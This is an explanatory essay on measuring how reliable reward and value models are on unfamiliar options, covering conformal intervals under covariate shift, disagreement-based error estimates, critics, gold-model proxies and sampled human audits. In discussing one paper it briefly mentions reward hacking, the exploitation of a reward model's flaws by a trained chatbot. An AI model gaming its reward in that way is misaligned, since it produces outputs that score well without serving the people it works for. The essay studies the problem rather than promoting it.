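Measuring a value model's calibration means counting how often its confident verdicts turn out to be right, which nobody can do for options without a human judgment. If the town installs one recording bench for a month, it finds out whether residents mind and whether the model's confidence in its score was justified. Without the trial, the town has nothing to compare the confidence figure with.

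A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days can check how often it rained, whatever the forecast was, but a human judgment of a park proposal exists only if someone asks a person for it. The calibration errors in *RewardUQ*, for example, compare the models' probabilities with human choices on the same pairs of answers, so a developer can compute them only for pairs that people have compared.

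Several methods estimate how reliable a model is on new options without collecting new judgments, but each relies on an assumption instead.

### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses a model's past errors to build intervals with a coverage guarantee. Suppose the town wants 90% intervals and keeps 19 rated proposals out of training.

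1. Compute how far the model's score is from the residents' rating on each of the 19 proposals.
2. Sort these errors and take the one at position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, say 0.8.
3. Give every new proposal an interval of its score plus or minus 0.8.

If the new proposal comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. There is a 90% chance that it is among the 18 smallest, in which case the interval contains the residents' rating. This holds for any model, but a bad one gets wide intervals. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 20 proposals was equally probable.

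The 90% coverage is an average over proposals, so the misses can all fall on one kind of proposal. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, whose extension of the method is described below, cite proofs that guaranteeing 90% coverage for each input, however the data are distributed, would require intervals of infinite expected length.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the town might have collected. Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that about half of large calibration sets give intervals that cover too little. The town can allow for this by aiming for higher coverage. With 1,000 calibration proposals, a town that builds 93.9% intervals can be 95% sure that they cover at least 90% of new proposals.

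### Reweighting when the options change

New options are rarely exchangeable with old ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, handle the case where the mix of options changes but people's judgments of any given option stay the same. Let $w(x)$ be how many times more likely option $x$ is among the new options than among the old ones. For a new option $x$, each past error gets the share $p_i$, and the remaining share $p_\infty$ goes to an error of infinite size, which stands for the unknown error on $x$:

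$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_\infty = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The interval reaches out to the smallest error at which the shares add up to 90%. With equal weights this is the ordinary method.

Large weights mean that a few old options have to stand in for many new ones. Suppose 990 of 1,000 calibration options have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 have a weight of 50. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size gives

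$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} = \frac{(99 + 500)^2}{9.9 + 25{,}000} \approx 14,$$

so the 1,000 options are worth about 14. For a new option that also has a weight of 50, $p_\infty$ is 50/649, or 7.7%. A 90% interval must then be wide enough to include the largest error among the 10 heavy options. A 95% interval is infinite, because all the finite errors together have a share of only 92.3%.

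The less likely an option was among the old ones, the larger its weight. Once $p_\infty$ exceeds 10%, the 90% interval covers every possible score. Options that could never have appeared in the calibration data have infinite weight, and the theorem excludes them. An infinite interval is appropriate when the model is guessing, but it doesn't help in choosing between two new options.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from NASA wing sections. They fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data and calibrated 90% intervals on another quarter. They then resampled the rest to favour certain values of two of the five features. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of the measurements without this resampling and 82.2% with it. Weighted intervals raised coverage on the resampled data to 90.8%. The resampled data contained only measurements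 from the original dataset, so the test included no new kinds of options.

### Where the weights come from

In the noise experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues chose the shift and so knew the weights. A developer usually has to estimate them, and can do so without any new judgments by training a classifier to tell the new options from the calibration options. If the classifier gives an option a probability $p$ of being new, its weight is $p/(1-p)$. Estimated weights also worked in the experiment, with an average coverage of 91.0%, but it had only five features, which made estimation manageable. Tibshirani and colleagues say that estimating such weights would be difficult with many features, and a reward model's hidden state can have thousands.

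In the experiments that used random forests as the classifier, the estimated probability of being new was exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which makes the weight infinite. The probabilities were therefore limited to between 0.01 and 0.99. This is sensible when no option in the dataset is really new, but it removes the warning for options that are. The largest possible weight is now 99, so if the calibration weights add up to 1,000, an option that the classifier gives a probability of 1 of being new has a $p_\infty$ of only 9% and gets a finite 90% interval.

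Weighting can't correct the interval if people judge the same features differently in winter. Suppose the features are the balcony, the kitchen and the distance from the sea, and the winter listings have the same mix of these as the summer ones. Every weight is then 1, so the January flat gets the same interval as a summer flat with the same features, even though people judge the two differently. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes in its definition of covariate shift the assumption that judgments of options with the same features don't change. Unrated winter listings can't show whether this assumption holds.

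A guarantee can be valid even if the intervals are wrong for the options that matter. In an example from Pournaderi, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the new population, and the two populations are otherwise alike. The weights that correct for this difference are about 21 inside the group and 0.99 outside it. A worst-case analysis treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is. Pournaderi proves that the reduction instead depends mainly on the average weight in the 5% of the new population where weights are highest. That average is 5.2 here, so 1,000 options count as about 190 rather than 48, which makes a 95% guarantee practical. But all the intervals in the group could be wrong without breaking the guarantee, since the group is only 1% of the population and the guarantee allows 5% of intervals to be wrong.

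Pournaderi also proves that any method that sets one threshold from the calibration errors must incur some penalty, which can be large even for moderate shifts. When the weights go up to 4 and the town wants to be 95% sure of 95% coverage, the simplest of Pournaderi's bounds needs about 9,600 calibration options before the intervals are informative, and a sharper one needs about 1,100.

### The interval around a winner

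Searching for a high score breaks exchangeability even when every option is of a familiar kind. In the earlier case where the town's proposals are all equally good and the model's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval contains the true value of a randomly chosen proposal 90% of the time. It contains the true value of the highest-scoring proposal only 60% of the time when there are 10 proposals, and 0.6% of the time when there are 100.

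Weighting the calibration options can correct for this if the candidates are independent draws from the same source. An option that outscores a share $u$ of ordinary options is $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely to be the best of $N$ as to be a random draw, so that is its weight. The effective sample size is then the number of calibration options times $(2N-1)/N^2$. With 1,000 calibration options, it is about 20 for the best of 100 and 2 for the best of 1,000, and in the second case the 90% interval is usually infinite. When a chatbot is trained with reinforcement learning, its answers change in ways that no such formula describes.

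### Conformal intervals for reward models

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) applies conformal prediction to a reward model. Its method, UARM, needs numerical ratings rather than comparisons, because a comparison gives no score from which to compute an error. The reward model estimates the values that the rating falls below 10% of the time, 20% of the time and so on. These estimates, called quantiles, divide the scale into bands, and the middle one is used as the score. For each calibration answer, the method starts from the narrowest block and counts how many neighbouring bands it takes to include the actual rating. The conformal step then picks the number of bands that is enough for 90% of the calibration answers.

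Pan and colleagues use the width of the interval to protect a popular training method, group relative policy optimisation, which rates each answer by its distance from the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. In their illustration, a wordy answer that ignores the request for a brief tip gets a score of 20, while a good answer gets 8. The group's average is 9, so training would discourage the good answer and strongly encourage the wordy one. UARM multiplies each answer's advantage by

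$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where the noise variance comes from the width of the answer's interval. With a signal variance of 4, the factor is 0.8 for a noise variance of 1 and 0.1 for a noise variance of 36. (The paper's formula converts the full width of the interval where a bell curve calls for half of it. The noise variance therefore comes out four times too large, and the method is more cautious than intended.)

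The coverage theorem assumes that the calibration answers and the chatbot's new answers are exchangeable. Pan and colleagues took the calibration answers from the training split of each dataset, but the chatbot's answers move towards whatever scores highly throughout training. They acknowledge that severe shift during training may make the method less reliable.

The tests of UARM use the ordinary test splits of three datasets, so they don't measure reliability under such a shift. On the HelpSteer dataset, UARM's scores explained 54% of the variation in ratings for the half of the test answers it marked as least uncertain, compared with 36% for a random half and 44% for the weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues. Interval width is therefore a useful guide to error on familiar answers. These results don't show how often the intervals contained the rating. The abstract also reports less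 reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's flaws, but the main experiments involve no chatbot training, and the paper leaves broader tests of reward hacking to future work.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Other methods estimate a model's overall accuracy on new data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. Two networks disagreed on about as many new images as each got wrong. In one set of experiments on small photographs, networks with different starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of the images and were wrong on 33.7%. If this held everywhere, developers could count disagreements to estimate error without labels.

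The result is surprising because two networks with an error rate of 33.7% could disagree on anything from none of the images to 67.4% of them. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement and error match on average if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Take all the pairs of answers for which a share $q$ of the members pick A. Two random members disagree with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, A is the better answer in a share $q$ of these pairs. A random member is wrong with probability $1-q$ when A is better and $q$ when B is better, which again gives $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$. Without calibration, the two come apart:

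| Share of members that pick A | How often A is better | Two random members disagree | A random member is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 80% | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The last row is a shared error. Kohli's nine judges gave a milder example, since their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular. The disagreement rate is the error rate predicted by the ensemble's own probabilities, so using it to check the ensemble assumes those probabilities are calibrated. Checking their calibration on new data requires labels for that data, and a developer who had those labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after seeing a preprint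 of the objection.

Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration carries over, by training 25 networks on one set of photographs and testing them on new photographs from that set and on a mixture that included pictures from another source. On both, every measure of calibration got worse on images with more disagreement, and the mixture was worse overall. The estimate is therefore least trustworthy where a developer most needs it. Actual error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. The theory doesn't explain this, but it could be useful for ranking.

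### Thresholds, lines and critics

Other estimates need no labels on the new data. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, set a threshold on the model's confidence. If a reward model is right on 85% of familiar pairs, the developer finds the confidence level that 85% of familiar pairs exceed, say 0.7. If only 60% of the new pairs exceed 0.7, the method predicts 60% accuracy on them. In tests on several kinds of shift, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Kirsch and Gal note that these estimates also get worse as the shift grows, because the threshold comes from familiar data.

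Models' accuracy on new data, plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, often falls on a straight line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that when it does, the rates at which pairs of models agree also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can find the agreement line without labels and use it to estimate accuracy on new data. For example, if agreement on new data is 0.8 times agreement on familiar data, minus 0.05, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data should have about 67% accuracy on new data. If the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the method doesn't apply, which gives developers a partial check on whether to use it. The pattern held across a wide range of networks and test sets, but Baek and colleagues don't claim that it is universal.

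Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for a bad case instead of a typical one. They train a critic, a model that agrees with the original as much as possible on familiar data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on new data minus the rate on familiar data. The original model's new error equals its familiar error plus its discrepancy with the right answers. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, then

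$$\text{new error} \le \text{familiar error} + \text{critic's discrepancy}.$$

If the model is wrong on 10% of familiar pairs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar pairs and 30% of new ones, the model's error on new pairs is at most 10 + (30 − 2) = 38%, plus an allowance for the limited number of examples. In the three-feature example, the critic is the member with weights (−1, 2, 1), which an engineer trained to disagree with the first.

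The bound holds if the critic disagrees with the model more than the right answers do. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because nobody chose the right answers to make the model look bad. But a critic with no heating feature won't find the January problem.

### Two towns with the same data

Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, identifying a model's accuracy on new data is as hard as identifying the best possible predictor for those data. Every method of estimating that accuracy therefore depends on assumptions, stated or not, about how the new data differ from the training data.

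Imagine two towns whose residents have given the same ratings to the same ordinary proposals, and which have trained the same value model on those ratings. Each town now faces the same 100 choices between a plan for benches that record people and a plan for new trees, and the model prefers the benches every time. In the first town, residents don't mind being recorded and would choose the benches in all 100 cases, so the model's accuracy is 100%. In the second, residents would choose the trees in all 100, so its accuracy is 0%.

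A method that uses only the ratings, the model and the unjudged plans gets the same input in both towns, so it must return the same estimate. If the estimate is 90%, it is off by 10 points in the first town and 90 in the second. Any estimate is off by at least 50 points in one of the towns. More ratings of ordinary proposals don't help, because they would be the same in both towns. Afrin and Shihab make the same point about ensembles, using two worlds with the same scores.

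For choices between two options, a method that correctly estimated any model's accuracy could also be used to find the best predictor. A developer could reverse the model's verdict on one of the 100 choices and run the estimate again. The estimate would rise by one point if the original verdict was wrong and fall by one point if it was right. After repeating this for each choice, the developer would know every resident's choice without asking anyone.

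The methods above respond differently to the recording benches, depending on whether the model's features register the recording at all.

| Method | Features register the recording | Features don't register it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal intervals, with exact weights | Infinite interval | Same interval as for ordinary benches |
| Counting disagreements, or the agreement line | Depends on whether the members happen to treat recording differently | Same estimate as for ordinary benches |
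| Confidence threshold | Depends on whether confidence happens to fall | Same estimate as for ordinary benches |
| Critic | Bound of up to 100% error | Same bound as for ordinary benches |

In the first column, the conformal intervals and the critic both correctly indicate that the data are inconclusive. In the second, every method treats the benches as familiar.

### Checks that need no answers

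Some inconsistencies in an uncertainty estimate can be detected without labels. But Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* that epistemic uncertainty has no objectively correct value to check against, because it depends on the prior. In the three-feature example, the Bayesian linear head gave the ambiguous option (1,0,1) an uncertainty of 0.72, nearly all of which comes from assuming that each weight has a standard deviation of 1 before training. With a standard deviation of 2, the uncertainty is 1.42, and the 200 comparisons can't show which assumption is better.

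Fellaji and colleagues propose two requirements instead. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, and it should rise when the model becomes more flexible, because more functions fit the same data. They prove that the usual measure meets the first requirement on average under exact Bayesian inference. A single surprising judgment can still increase uncertainty.

They then tested deep ensembles, dropout at test time and a method in which a single network predicts its own uncertainty. All three violated the second requirement at every training set size, with larger models giving lower uncertainty estimates. The first requirement mostly held, with some blatant exceptions. Fellaji and colleagues attribute the failures to poor approximation of the Bayesian posterior. They designed an extra training term for ensembles, based on the idea that uncertainty should be highest when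 there are no data. In their experiments, ensembles trained with this term met both requirements without losing accuracy.

Failing a check of this kind is strong evidence that something is wrong with the estimates, but passing is only weak evidence that they are right, because neither requirement involves the true answers. An ensemble could satisfy both requirements with uncertainties that are all ten times too small.

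### Stand-ins for the missing answers

Developers can also use a gold model in place of the missing human judgments. This is the large reward model treated as the truth in overoptimisation experiments, and it can score any option, however strange. Developers can then compute a calibration error on options far from the human data, but only against the gold model's scores.

In the earlier example, half of the small model's error variance of 1 came from copying the gold model. Suppose the disagreement in an ensemble of such models correctly captures the other half. Measured against the gold model, the error variance and the estimated variance are both 0.5, so the calibration looks perfect. Measured against people, the ensemble's 95% intervals contain the right value only 83% of the time. Failing this kind of test is more informative than passing it, because an uncertainty estimate that misses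 the errors of models trained on the gold model's own labels is unlikely to do better with real people.

Later human judgment is the closest equivalent to checking a forecast against the next day's weather, but someone has to choose which options get judged. If the town builds only the winning proposals, it can find the model's errors on those but not the good proposals that the model underrated. If it asks residents only about flagged proposals, it never finds the mistakes among the unflagged ones. A random sample that includes unflagged options avoids both problems. If 59 randomly chosen unflagged verdicts all turn out to be right, the town can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged verdicts in that batch are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 verdicts, all of them right.

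Such an audit applies to the batch it sampled from. It works well for checking a value model that will score thousands more proposals for benches with sensors. It can't be done for a decision that comes up once, such as whether to make the river a legal person, because a single outcome can't show whether 80% confidence was too high.

### What a passed test shows about options further out

The remaining stand-in for unjudged options is a set of options that differ from the training data but that people can still judge. A developer can leave one kind of proposal, such as playgrounds, out of training and then check the model's confidence against residents' ratings of playgrounds. Most of the evidence in this field comes from tests like this, including the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues.

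Passing one such test is weak evidence that a method will pass the next. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues used pictures of the same seven classes of object in four styles. For networks pretrained on a large set of photographs and then trained on photographs of the seven classes, disagreement was close to the actual error on paintings but not on cartoons or sketches. Caldeira and Nord's pendulum ensemble was likewise well calibrated just outside its training range but less so further out.

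Testing on many kinds gives a stronger result. Suppose the town leaves out each of nine kinds of proposal in turn and records how far the model's accuracy fell short of its stated confidence. If a tenth kind is exchangeable with the nine, the chance that its shortfall is larger than all of theirs is at most 10%, by the same rank argument used in conformal prediction. This bound depends on the number of kinds tested, so collecting 100,000 ratings within the nine doesn't lower it.

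The argument holds only if the tenth kind is, in effect, a random draw from the same source as the other nine. Residents could judge all nine because they already knew about playgrounds, paths and flower beds. The tenth kind may be unjudged because it is new, hard to picture or slow to show its effects. Those are also reasons to expect larger errors on it, so the 10% figure could be much too low.
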